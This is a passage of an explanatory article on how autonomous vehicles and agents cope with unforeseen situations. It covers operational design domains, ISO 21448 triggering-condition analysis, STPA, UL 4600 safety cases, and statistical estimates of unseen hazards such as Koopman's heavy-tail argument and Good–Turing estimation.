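# Open-world operation and the unknown-unknowns problem for autonomous systems

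## What makes an open world hard for autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person controlling each step. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Software agents already work on people's computers, and researchers are building drones to inspect mines and robots to catch debris in orbit. Developers design and test these systems for the situations they can think of, then release them into surroundings that also contain situations they did not think of. This is the unknown-unknowns problem, and it has no general solution. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 30 specialists, describes the assurance of autonomous systems (giving people good grounds for trusting them) as unresolved. It lists unpredictable physical surroundings among the main difficulties.

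A simple road scene illustrates most of the difficulty. A driverless car approaches a stop sign where a person is standing with one hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is probably a pedestrian, so the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the pole is loose and the person is holding it up, the person is directing traffic at roadworks, so the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

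The safety engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that any respectable training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. The correct behaviour depends on how these relate to one another, for example whether a road worker is holding the stop sign. The clues to this are patchy. The worker should be wearing a high-visibility vest but may not be, the roadworks may be out of view around a corner, and a detailed map of the permanent signs can be wrong or missing. Similarly, a school crossing guard's paddle means "stay stopped" when held out but nothing when it hangs at the guard's side.

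### Open worlds and the limits people put on them

An open world is an operating environment, such as public roads, whose objects, events and combinations nobody can list in advance. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet over its lifetime, so they can reduce the resulting risk but never eliminate it. They also argue that this difficulty is separate from those of machine learning. The programmers of a car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would still have to anticipate cases such as a stop sign on a loose pole.

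Engineers narrow the problem by specifying an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, mentions limits on weather, geography and time of day, and road features that must be present or absent. Regulators now use the idea too. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises draft United Nations rules that require a manufacturer to describe where its system may drive, on what kinds of road and at what speed limits, in which weather and light, and among what other traffic. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

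An ODD limits the conditions a vehicle must handle, but unforeseen situations can still arise within it. The stop-sign scene can happen on a dry afternoon, on a mapped street with a low speed limit, well inside the ODD of any city robotaxi. The vehicle may also encounter conditions outside its ODD. BSI (2023) notes in a companion entry that the area in which a company deploys its vehicles may contain such conditions, and fog can appear during a trip. In older kinds of system, a human operator was responsible for staying within the limits, as a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that with no driver aboard, this responsibility falls to the vehicle by default, and that the vehicle also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside its ODD.

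### Gaps in what a system has learned

Most current systems learn a large part of their behaviour from recorded examples, so gaps in those examples matter. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the system's training data. If developers collected driving data only on sunny days, rain is out-of-distribution because it changes the statistics of both the camera images and the car's grip on the road.

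An edge case, as defined here, is a situation under-represented in, or missing from, what the system was trained and tested on. It need not seem unusual to people. For example, a heavy parka is an edge case if every recording was made in summer. Koopman objects to the everyday use of the term to mean something bizarre, because companies can use it to dismiss an embarrassing incident.

The two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. Oil spilled on a dry road is part of the everyday driving that the data are meant to represent, and it may be missing only because the sample was too small. Koopman worries more about a "heavy tail", in which there are so many kinds of rare event that together they account for much of the risk.

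Gaps of this sort take different shapes:

- **An object or condition never seen.** Koopman has come across stop signs at naval air stations that protect crossing jet fighters. A flooded road is a less exotic case. Nothing in the training data lies nearby, so the system has no basis for a response.
- **A condition between two familiar ones.** Suppose the data contain many dry roads and many wet ones. After the rain stops, the surface is damp but free of puddles, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet when the right speed lies somewhere in the middle.
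- **A new combination of familiar things.** The hand, the pole and the sign are each ordinary, and only their arrangement is new.

Once somebody notices that flooded or damp roads are missing from the data, collecting more data from the right places will often solve the problem. New combinations of familiar objects are harder to handle. A check for unfamiliar objects would not flag the stop-sign scene, because every object in the scene is familiar.

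### Known and unknown, safe and hazardous

The gaps described so far are gaps in data. Safety engineers also sort scenarios by a separate factor, what the people responsible for a system know. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Its successor, the standard ISO 21448, which ISO (2022) published under the same title, keeps the four groups. The examples in the table are for an imaginary robotaxi.

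| Group | Example | What the developers try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known and safe | An ordinary stop sign on an empty street | Keep this group as large as possible |
| Known and hazardous | Tests show that the car drives off while a worker still holds up a stop sign | Improve the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown and hazardous | The car brakes in fast traffic for a stop sign printed on a backpack, and nobody has thought of testing this | Find such scenarios, with an acceptable level of effort |
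| Unknown and safe | An ice-cream van in winter, never tested, which the car happens to handle well | Nothing; the group is there for completeness |

The aim is to shrink the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. When a team discovers a hazardous scenario, the scenario moves from unknown to known, so a successful search at first lengthens the list of known hazards. The team then repairs the system or forbids its use in those conditions, and the scenario joins the known and safe group. Developers can test whether a repair for a known hazard worked, but they have only indirect arguments that few unknown hazards are left. Because they search only to an "acceptable level of effort", they will stop before the search is complete.

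An unknown unknown here means a hazardous situation that nobody responsible for the system has thought of. An edge case is defined by the data instead, so developers can be aware of one without having any examples of it. For instance, they may know that roads flood but have no recordings of floods. Flooding is then both an edge case and a known hazard, and the only uncertainty is when and how often it will occur.

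People in US defense procurement were using the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" by the late 1960s. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, made "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing in February 2002. When a journalist raised reports that there was no direct link between Iraq's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction, Rumsfeld distinguished things we know we don't know from "the ones we don't know we don't know". In *Known and Unknown*, he recalls first hearing a variant of the phrase from William R. Graham, a former head of NASA, when both served on a commission on missile threats in the late 1990s. Members of that commission worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened. A safety team makes the same mistake if it takes a run of uneventful test drives as proof that no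 hazards remain.

### Broken parts, bad specifications and missing training

Accidents in an open world can come from component failures as well as gaps in training, and the remedy depends on the cause. A component fails when it stops doing what its designers intended. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, gives the example of a damaged camera in its summary *ISO 21448 SOTIF*. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers such faults. Engineers who apply it assume the intended behaviour is safe and look for ways the electronics might depart from it.

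When a specification is inadequate, a system's intended behaviour can be hazardous even though nothing is broken. Koopman and Widen cite a US recall of a driving system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, against traffic law. The system did this without any sensor failure or missing data. A specification can also be inadequate because it leaves something out. ISO (2021), in the draft of the later standard, gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps.

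A training gap occurs when the learned part of the system fails even though the developers intended the right behaviour and the hardware works. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. It had apparently never been trained in rain or near construction zones, where people wear yellow, and it had learned to treat yellow things as road signs.

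Koopman goes further, saying that unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an edge case, something on which the system was under-trained. This definition is too broad. Programmers chose the rolling stops, and more training examples would not have changed the rule they wrote. No error could count against the definition either, since it treats every error as evidence of insufficient training. In practice, it does stop a company from using "edge case" as an excuse. Separating the causes is still useful, because a new camera, a rewritten rule and a larger training set fix different problems.

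### Why a complete list is out of reach

The obvious response to all this is to write down every situation and test each one. A small count shows what that involves. Suppose a team describes a road scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, whether a pedestrian is present and whether that pedestrian is touching a pole. Each feature doubles the number of possible scenes, so 20 of them give

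2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

A simulator that ran one combination per second would take about 12 days to cover every combination of 20 binary features, which is feasible, but 34 years to cover 30 features. Each combination describes a scene, which is a snapshot, whereas ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes. Two successive scenes with 20 features each allow 2⁴⁰ sequences, or about 1.1 trillion.

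These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect, because many combinations are impossible or harmless, and problems often require only a few features to occur together. Twenty features form 190 pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, so there are 760 cases to cover. Every test scene covers 190 of them. The stop-sign problem involves only two features, a hand on the pole and a loose pole, so a modest set of well-chosen tests would include it.

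But it would do so only if somebody had put "the pole is loose" on the list. An unknown unknown is very often a twenty-first feature that the team never wrote down, and no amount of work on the other twenty will reveal it. Real features are also rarely yes-or-no. A sign can lean, or be half hidden by a branch.

The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that developers will never bring the rate of failures close to zero by fixing each problem as it appears. The argument is that the number of possible combinations of conditions grows exponentially with the number of ways the world can vary, and each rare problem arises from a different combination, so fixing one leaves the others in place. This depends heavily on rare problems having little in common. A learning system that has seen one worker with a hand-held sign may well cope better with the next, in which case a single fix covers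 many combinations. How far fixes generalize in this way has to be measured by experiment.

Koopman's related but more measured view is that developers don't have to catch every edge case, but they must catch enough that people will accept the residual risk. This is the risk that remains after all safety measures, including risk from situations that nobody has identified. Companies first assumed that enough data would eventually capture every edge case, but after spending tens of billions of dollars they found that there were too many. Koopman thinks robotaxis are at least a decade from an acceptable level of residual risk, if they can reach it at all without human help.

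### Four tasks

If the list can't be completed, developers have to work on several fronts, before release and after it.

The first task is to find hazardous situations before the public does. Developers search for them by analysing the design, running simulations and driving test vehicles, and the results depend on where they look. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robot arm for grasping orbital debris, in which requirements that appeared to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

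The second difficulty is estimating, once the search stops, how much danger remains in situations that nobody has found. This is an unusual statistical problem because those events are missing from the record.

The third task, recognising the unfamiliar, takes place during operation. The system has to detect that it has met something outside its competence in time to respond. Koopman notes that machine learning is poorly suited to this because it tends to be over-confident in cases it was not trained for. A car that misreads a stop sign with high confidence gets no signal to slow down or call for help.

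Finally, a system needs a fallback for when it cannot continue its task safely. For an automated vehicle, the goal is a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a safe place. The vehicle often also contacts remote assistance, a person elsewhere who helps when it cannot determine what to do. Other machines need different fallbacks. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, mentions circling in mid-air and cutting power to the motors. The workshop report describes a mine-inspection drone whose developers had it retrace its path and land if it lost its signal. None of these fallbacks is safe everywhere. For example, a robotaxi that stops because it cannot determine what to do may block a fire engine.

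Engineers worked out much of this for machines that move, but software now raises the same problem. An agent is an AI system, here usually built on a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model either calls a tool, such as a command line or another program, or replies to the user. The tool's output becomes part of the text on which the model bases its next step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that self-driving cars run the same general kind of loop.

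Some software agents are given a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks require, a restriction similar to an ODD. General-purpose agents have no such boundary. A car has one task, driving, and a handful of controls, so only the situations it meets on the road are open-ended. For a general-purpose agent, the tasks and actions are open-ended too, because users may ask for almost anything and the agent can edit files, use the internet and run almost any program from a command line.

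## ISO 21448 and the search for triggering conditions

When carmakers began to automate driving, they already had ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics. Engineers who follow it rate the danger from each malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily a driver could keep control. They then design safeguards to match. The standard does not cover dangers that arise when nothing in the car has malfunctioned.

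Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) give a simple example in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a report for the US Department of Transportation. A car driving itself along a highway in good weather, well inside its ODD, reaches a stretch where glare is too strong for its front camera. Nothing has broken, so there is no failure for an ISO 26262 analysis to examine. ISO mentions similar causes, such as an algorithm that handles variations in sensor input poorly or a planning decision that people do not expect.

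ISO 21448 is meant to fill this gap. ISO first issued it in 2019 as a publicly available specification, a provisional kind of standard, for driver-assistance systems that a person supervises. The full standard, published in 2022, extends to every level of automation and adds a clause on monitoring vehicles after release. It covers foreseeable misuse by drivers and hazards from remote assistance, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. ISO registered a project for a second edition in October 2025 and began a study of a working draft in July 2026. The draft's stated scope is so far identical to that of the 2022 edition, which is still current as of early December 2026.

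### From a snowy kerb to an injury

The standard is based on a model of how harm can occur without a fault. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, illustrates this model with a vehicle passing a bus stop in winter.

| Link in the chain | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The vehicle is poor at perceiving the edges of its lane |
| Triggering condition | Snow covers the kerb |
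| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle drives over the kerb |
| Hazard | It no longer keeps a safe distance from people |
| Scenario condition | People are waiting at the bus stop beside the lane |
| Harm | The vehicle hits and injures someone |

The chain starts when snow hides the kerb from a vehicle that has weak lane perception and cannot locate the kerb without seeing it. The bad driving that follows leads to an injury because people happen to be at the bus stop. Engineers can therefore improve the perception, keep the vehicle off snowy roads, or make it slow down near every bus stop. Slowing down would also help if the kerb were hidden by something they had not anticipated, such as wet leaves.

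Triggering conditions are the hardest links to find, because they lie in the open world outside the vehicle.

### The process, applied to a highway chauffeur

Becker and colleagues worked through the 2019 version of ISO 21448 for a "highway chauffeur", a generic Level 3 system that keeps a car in its lane and changes lanes on highways. At Level 3, the system drives and monitors the road by itself, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. The team worked on paper, without simulations or road tests, and interviewed industry experts about how companies carry out the later steps.

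The process starts with a description of the function. The chauffeur drives at up to 80 mph on divided highways, away from ramps and junctions, using cameras and radar supplemented by GPS and maps. The description must name the sensors and algorithms and their known weaknesses. ISO 26262 does not require that much detail at this stage, but ISO 21448 does because its later steps examine those weaknesses.

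The engineers then identify hazards. The chauffeur has four:

- it leaves its lane or the road;
- it changes into a lane where something is in the way;
- it stops partway through a lane change;
- it interferes with a more important safety system, such as emergency braking.

A hazard needs further work if it could injure someone and the driver could not easily control it. Becker and colleagues assumed an inattentive driver, so all four hazards needed further work. In the 2022 standard, engineers also decide at this point how much residual risk they will accept.

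The next step is to search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Becker and colleagues found 81 "triggering events", as ISO called these conditions in 2019. Fifty-nine arise from the limits of sensors, algorithms and other parts of the system. For example, a film of water on the radar antenna can weaken its signal, or a car in the next lane can brake during a lane change, so that the planned path no longer fits. The other 22 concern the driver and the controls. For example, a driver may switch the system on outside its ODD or be asleep when it hands back control.

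For every condition, the engineers must judge whether the system's response is good enough. The chauffeur is too generic for numbers, but Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, analysed a real machine, a wheeled test robot with an emergency brake. The robot brakes when an obstacle comes closer than

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b,

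where v is its speed, ρ its response time, a the most it could accelerate before responding, and b its braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the formula gives

13.9 + 1.0 + 25.2 ≈ 40 metres.

This distance is safe on dry asphalt. Suppose heavy rain reduces the braking deceleration to an illustrative 3 m/s². The robot now needs 57 metres to stop but still starts braking only 40 metres from the obstacle, and in the worst case it hits the obstacle at about 36 km/h. The lidar detected the obstacle and the program applied its formula correctly. The insufficiency is the program's use of a fixed value for b, and the rain is the triggering condition.

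If the response is not good enough, the engineers change the design or narrow the ODD. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues propose that the robot should detect rain and assume weaker brakes. Becker and colleagues list 126 possible measures for the chauffeur, including barring it from reversible lanes that have no solid barrier against oncoming traffic. That restriction removes one demand on the car's perception but adds another, because drivers may not know which barriers are adequate and the car therefore has to recognise a forbidden lane from its maps and sensors.

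Testing covers both known and unknown scenarios. For known scenarios, engineers check that the repairs work by, for example, varying the rainfall or feeding noise into the sensors. They also check that the car succeeds for the right reason, since a car on a road with stray markings may follow the correct line by luck. For unknown scenarios, they drive on public roads, feed in random inputs and simulate unusual traffic to find problems that the analysis missed. Then they compare the residual risk with the limit they set earlier. Human driving is one possible benchmark for that limit. US light vehicles have 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles on highways.

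The manufacturer monitors the vehicles after release. If a new hazard appears, the team evaluates and resolves it, which can require more design changes and tests.

### How STPA leads to a triggering condition

Becker and colleagues found many of the 81 events using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. STPA treats safety as a control problem. Even if every component works properly, accidents can happen when a controller, human or machine, gives a command that is wrong for the circumstances.

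An STPA has four steps. The analysts first state which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the system as a control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what feedback each part returns. Next, they ask in what contexts each command would be dangerous. A command given in such a context is called an unsafe control action. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might issue an unsafe control action.

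The chauffeur has three commands: shift sideways within the lane, change lanes, and ask the driver to take over. For the sideways shift, Becker and colleagues used two context variables. The first is whether the car moves towards or away from the lane centre. The second is whether its other systems are giving no steering commands, commands in the same direction, commands in the opposite direction, or several at once. The analysts tested each of the eight resulting contexts against six guide words, which are short prompts such as "too late", so this command alone raised 48 questions. They then used an algorithm to merge the overlapping answers.

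In one of the resulting unsafe control actions, the chauffeur steers away from the lane centre while trying to follow its lane. This leads directly to the hazard of leaving the lane, and the harm is a sideswipe if another car is alongside. The analysts examined each component to find out why a working system would steer this way. The chauffeur's "lane model", the program that turns camera images into lane boundaries, may mistake skid marks or the remains of old markings for lane lines. In the 2022 standard's terms, the skid marks are the triggering condition, and the lane model's inability to tell them from paint is the functional insufficiency.

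Becker and colleagues then looked for measures to prevent lane departures. The lane model should distinguish lane lines from tyre marks and shadows, with a false-positive rate within a limit that they left for each manufacturer to set. If the model exceeds this limit at any time, the car should hand control to the driver.

This handover works only if the car notices its mistake. Becker and colleagues express the problem as a condition on four probabilities:

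F ≥ P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄].

Here P₁ is the probability of meeting a triggering event that requires the driver to take over, and P₂ is the probability that the system fails to recognise it and gives no alert. P₃ is the probability that the driver fails to prevent harm when there is no alert, and P₄ is the same probability when there is one. F is the highest acceptable risk. The formula assumes that the four probabilities are independent, which they may not be. Becker and colleagues note that the data it needs are not readily available.

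Suppose, for illustration, that the system overlooks one event in ten, and that drivers fail half the time without an alert and once in a hundred times with one. The bracket is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059. Overlooked events are only a tenth of the total but account for 0.050 of the 0.059, or about 85% of the risk. A car following skid marks with high confidence is an example of an overlooked event.

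Some measures work even when nobody has identified the cause. For example, the car can compare its planned path with its actual path and hand over control if they diverge. Becker and colleagues suggest this for black ice and crosswinds, which the camera may not detect. It doesn't help with skid marks, because the car then accurately follows a wrong plan. A check against the map would be better, but ordinary GPS is accurate only to 2 to 5 metres, which is too imprecise to reliably place the car within a US highway lane about 3.7 metres wide.

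STPA is also an imperfect fit for ISO 21448. As Ahlbrecht and colleagues point out, an unsafe control action is often a command inside the vehicle, whereas hazardous behaviour usually means what the whole vehicle does on the road. More seriously, STPA has no systematic way to choose which operating conditions to consider. In the chauffeur analysis, the 48 questions cover every combination of the two context variables, but the analysts had to choose those variables themselves. Ahlbrecht and colleagues add a procedure for specifying intended behaviour and identifying departures from it, and demonstrate the procedure on a concept for an automated people mover.

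### Other aids to the search

Wan (2025) writes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, that "no mature methodology exists" for systematically identifying triggering conditions. Companies do have methods, including STPA, but none that lets any engineer reliably derive a vehicle's triggering conditions from its description.

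Wan proposes an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things in a field and how they relate. It links driving scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, and software uses these links to generate candidate triggering conditions. For example, if the vocabulary contains road markings, tar seams and a camera that confuses thin dark lines, a program could generate the combination before anyone has thought of it. This should make the search quicker and more even, although Wan claims only that it has the potential to advance automated analysis. People still have to supply the vocabulary, including items such as tar seams.

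Guide words can do a similar job for human error. ISO's 2019 document offered prompts such as "false recognition" and "unable" for thinking about what a driver might do wrong. In *A Safety Analysis and Verification Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2021) used such words for misuse and a separate four-step procedure for technical limits, then ran tests on a Level 3 vehicle. They describe two of the tests in detail, one for misuse and one for a technical limit, and both triggering events led to hazards. These methods can therefore find real dangers, but the tests were based on events the analysts had already identified and don't show how many others were missed.

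Models of error patterns refine the analysis by accounting for how long errors last. A detector that misses a parked car in a single camera frame does little harm, because the vehicle can brake slightly harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing it, the vehicle eventually gets too close to stop in time. For the test robot at 50 km/h, each tenth of a second of missed detection inside the 40-metre mark uses up 1.4 metres of stopping distance. Engineers can work backwards from a collision to find the longest detection gap the vehicle could tolerate, then limit how often longer gaps may occur. They can use this method to identify which errors matter, but they still have to find the conditions that cause long gaps.

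Data can add to expert judgement in the search for triggering conditions. Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), studied a system that detects vehicles with lidar. Experts first drew up a network of likely reasons for missed vehicles, including occlusion, reflections and weather. Statistical tests on recorded scenes then pointed to another condition, traffic density, which Adee added to the network.

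The experts had left out dense traffic, even though it is an ordinary condition. This is direct evidence that a careful list can have gaps and that data can fill some of them. The approach works best for common conditions, which leave plenty of records to analyse. Adee acknowledges that rare events are a limitation and that it is difficult to argue that the analysis is complete.

### Can the list ever be complete?

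Becker and colleagues did not claim that their own lists were complete. To prompt ideas, they assembled 210 scenario variables, many of them from a US database of fatal crashes. Codes for swerving vehicles, for example, led them to an event they might otherwise have missed. When lane markings disappear, the chauffeur may follow the car in front, which is unsafe if that car is weaving.

But the crashes in the database mostly involved human drivers, and machines can fail where people do not. One of the variables is a pedestrian whose dark clothing makes them hard to see. As described earlier, Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow. Yellow clothing makes people easier for human drivers to see, so an analyst would be unlikely to find that problem by studying the causes of human crashes.

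Broader entries could avoid such gaps, but they would be of little use to a test engineer. "The perception system may fail to recognise a person" covers yellow jackets and every other kind of clothing, and a list of a few such statements could even be complete, but it wouldn't tell the engineer what the person should wear. Becker and colleagues ran into this trade-off with faint lane markings, a broad entry that breaks down into raised reflective studs, short markings at roadworks, a change from asphalt to concrete, and other cases in a table that ends in an ellipsis. They found no guidance in the 2019 document on how specific to be and considered it unlikely that any analysis would capture every triggering event.

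This does not refute ISO 21448, which requires manufacturers to evaluate unknown scenarios and monitor their vehicles in the field, in addition to analysis, because the list of triggering conditions will have gaps. These steps can also support one another. The experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed described how a test drive might reveal a new combination of road conditions, and engineers could then add a car cutting in without waiting to encounter both together on the road.

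The reply is sound, but it leaves developers with the difficult question of when to stop testing. In the 2019 document, ISO asked developers to choose and justify a length of testing. One approach it offered was to set a target number of miles without a new hazardous scenario. The experts generally regarded this as a gap. They also thought developers were unlikely ever to find every unknown hazardous scenario. Each repair can introduce new problems, so the mileage count may have to start again. Working out how many miles are enough is a statistical problem, and the answer depends heavily on how many kinds of rare event there are.

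Field monitoring has a different weakness, in that the public encounters a hazard before the engineers do. That may be tolerable if the first sign is a car drifting briefly over a lane line and someone notices. Police crash records would not reveal such a drift, because they leave out near misses and many minor crashes. A manufacturer therefore has to search its own vehicles' data for small driving errors, including those the vehicles did not detect.

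### UL 4600 and the argument for safety

UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, takes a different approach by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has to set out its claims, reasoning and evidence, and an independent assessor examines the safety case. Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, first published the standard in 2020, with Koopman as its principal author.

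Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe UL 4600 as a checklist of necessary elements. It does contain long lists of things that a team might forget, and these lists have the same limits as any other taxonomy. But to meet the standard, a developer must also explain why its evidence is enough, which includes explaining how it will deal with surprises.

The main tool for this is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose a developer claims that its lane model mistakes other marks for lane lines less than once in a million miles. If the fleet records three such errors in its first million miles, the developer has strong reason to doubt the claim, even if nobody has crashed. Because the indicator counts errors regardless of their cause, it can reveal a triggering condition that nobody had identified.

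ISO 21448 and UL 4600 overlap a good deal. ISO presents ISO 21448 as "a general argument framework", and a developer can use a triggering-condition analysis as evidence in a UL 4600 safety case. The standards differ mostly in emphasis. An ISO 21448 analysis starts from hazards and works towards their causes, while UL 4600 requires the developer to commit to claims that later experience could contradict.

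Those claims can have gaps too, since nobody will measure a danger that no claim covers. Developers can partly guard against this with broad indicators, such as near misses per mile, which change when many different kinds of problems occur. But like broad entries in a list of triggering conditions, these indicators give engineers little idea of what went wrong.

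## Koopman's heavy-tail argument and the statistics of unseen events

To show that its cars have a critical mishap no more than once in 100 million miles, a developer should, by a common rule of thumb, test them for three to ten times that distance. The upper figure, a billion miles, is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman (2018) presented these numbers to a NASA workshop in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, then asked how much safer the cars would be after that driving if engineers fixed every problem they encountered. The answer depends on how many kinds of problem there are.

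Two hypothetical fleets each meet an unsafe surprise about once every million miles. The light-tail fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The heavy-tail fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Because the overall rates are equal, anyone who only counted surprises would think the fleets equally safe.

After a billion miles, each fleet has logged about 1,000 surprises. The light-tail fleet has encountered every kind about ten times, and with luck its engineers have fixed them all. The heavy-tail fleet has encountered only about 1% of its kinds, mostly once each. Even if every repair works, the other 99% remain, so a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs have increased the average distance between surprises by only 10,000 miles, to 1.01 million.

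Koopman calls this the heavy tail testing ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a June 2018 summary of the argument, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make such a fleet acceptably safe, so vehicles will also need a way to detect when they encounter something unexpected. The numbers are hypothetical. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide about the real world.

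### Telling the two fleets apart

A developer can find out which fleet it resembles by looking at how often the surprises in its log repeat. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. If the log holds n surprises, and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n.

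To see why, suppose one surprise is removed from the log at random. Its kind will be missing from the remaining entries if that kind was logged only once, which is true of f₁ of the n entries, a chance of f₁/n. The next surprise on the road is in much the same position as the removed one, so the chance that its kind is new should also be about f₁/n.

In the light-tail fleet's log, almost no kind of surprise appears only once, so the estimate is close to 0. The heavy-tail fleet's log has about 990 kinds that appear once and 5 that appear twice, which gives 990/1,000 = 0.99. Multiplying by the rate of one surprise per million miles gives 0.99 new surprises per million miles, or one every 1.01 million miles. This calculation uses only the log and gives the same figure as Koopman's.

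The fleets can be told apart well before a billion miles. The table gives the average results expected if engineers make no repairs until the end.

| Test miles | Surprises logged | Light tail: kinds seen | Light tail: estimate | Heavy tail: kinds seen | Heavy tail: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 100 million | 100 | 63 | 0.37 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 0.00 | 995 | 0.99 |

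At 10 million miles, the two fleets' logs look alike because almost every event in them is new. By 100 million miles, only the light-tail fleet's log has begun to show repeated events.

Estimating the number of unseen kinds is harder than estimating their combined probability. Chao's estimate, a standard formula from ecology, adds f₁²/2f₂ to the number of kinds seen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. For the heavy-tail fleet this gives about 99,000 kinds, close to the true 100,000. But if only three kinds had happened to repeat, instead of five, the estimate would have been about 164,000, while the Good–Turing estimate would hardly have changed.

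Software testers already use these ideas. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to find errors. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated the fuzzer as an ecologist collecting specimens and the program's behaviours as species. Over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing went on. Even when a tester has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because a first error would itself be a new species (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018).

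### What breaks the estimate

The formula assumes that surprises arrive independently, that the world stays the same, and that people agree on what counts as a kind of surprise. Driving strains all three assumptions. If a storm brings down branches across a city and 40 cars log a blocked lane in one afternoon, the log grows by 40 entries and the estimate falls, though nobody has learned anything about the other surprises not yet seen. Fuzzers also break the independence assumption, since they steer towards promising inputs. Böhme's estimates held up fairly well anyway, but that is weak reassurance for cars, because many of them can meet the same surprise at once when they share the same weather.

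Operating conditions also change when a company expands to new places. The robotaxi company Waymo notes that the cities in its safety data have no significant snow, so even a perfect estimate from its logs would not cover winter driving in Minneapolis.

A subtler problem is that the estimate depends on how finely surprises are divided into kinds. A stop sign printed on a backpack could count as the same kind of surprise as one printed on a T-shirt, or as a different kind. Finer distinctions produce more kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) encountered this problem in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They began with 14 activities, split them by the tilt of the sensor to get 44 kinds, and split those by intensity of movement to get 78. Each split increased the share of the data in thinly covered kinds. With still finer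 categories, about 95% of the data fell into kinds with fewer than five examples, and records of 275 hospital admissions gave about the same figure. Much of that 95% comes from the choice of categories and the small samples, since 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes leave few codes with five patients.

For safety work, it is sensible to count two surprises as the same kind if one repair would fix both. Engineers only find out whether a repair fixes both after trying it, so early estimates have to rely on their best guess.

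If engineers successfully fix each kind of failure as soon as it appears, every kind in the log is a singleton, and the estimate is 1 for both fleets. They can avoid this problem by logging situations, whether or not the car now handles them, and tracking how quickly new ones arrive. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a reliability consultancy's report on a German research project, describes such a method. Test cars record driving scenarios, software compares them with a database, and each new scenario gets a time stamp. JHP fits these times with the Crow-AMSAA model, in which the number of discoveries after a distance t is roughly λtᵝ. A value of β well below 1 means that new scenarios are becoming rarer. The heavy-tail fleet would have a β very close to 1 even after a billion miles.

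Neither method can count a surprise that no person or program noticed.

### Is real driving heavy-tailed?

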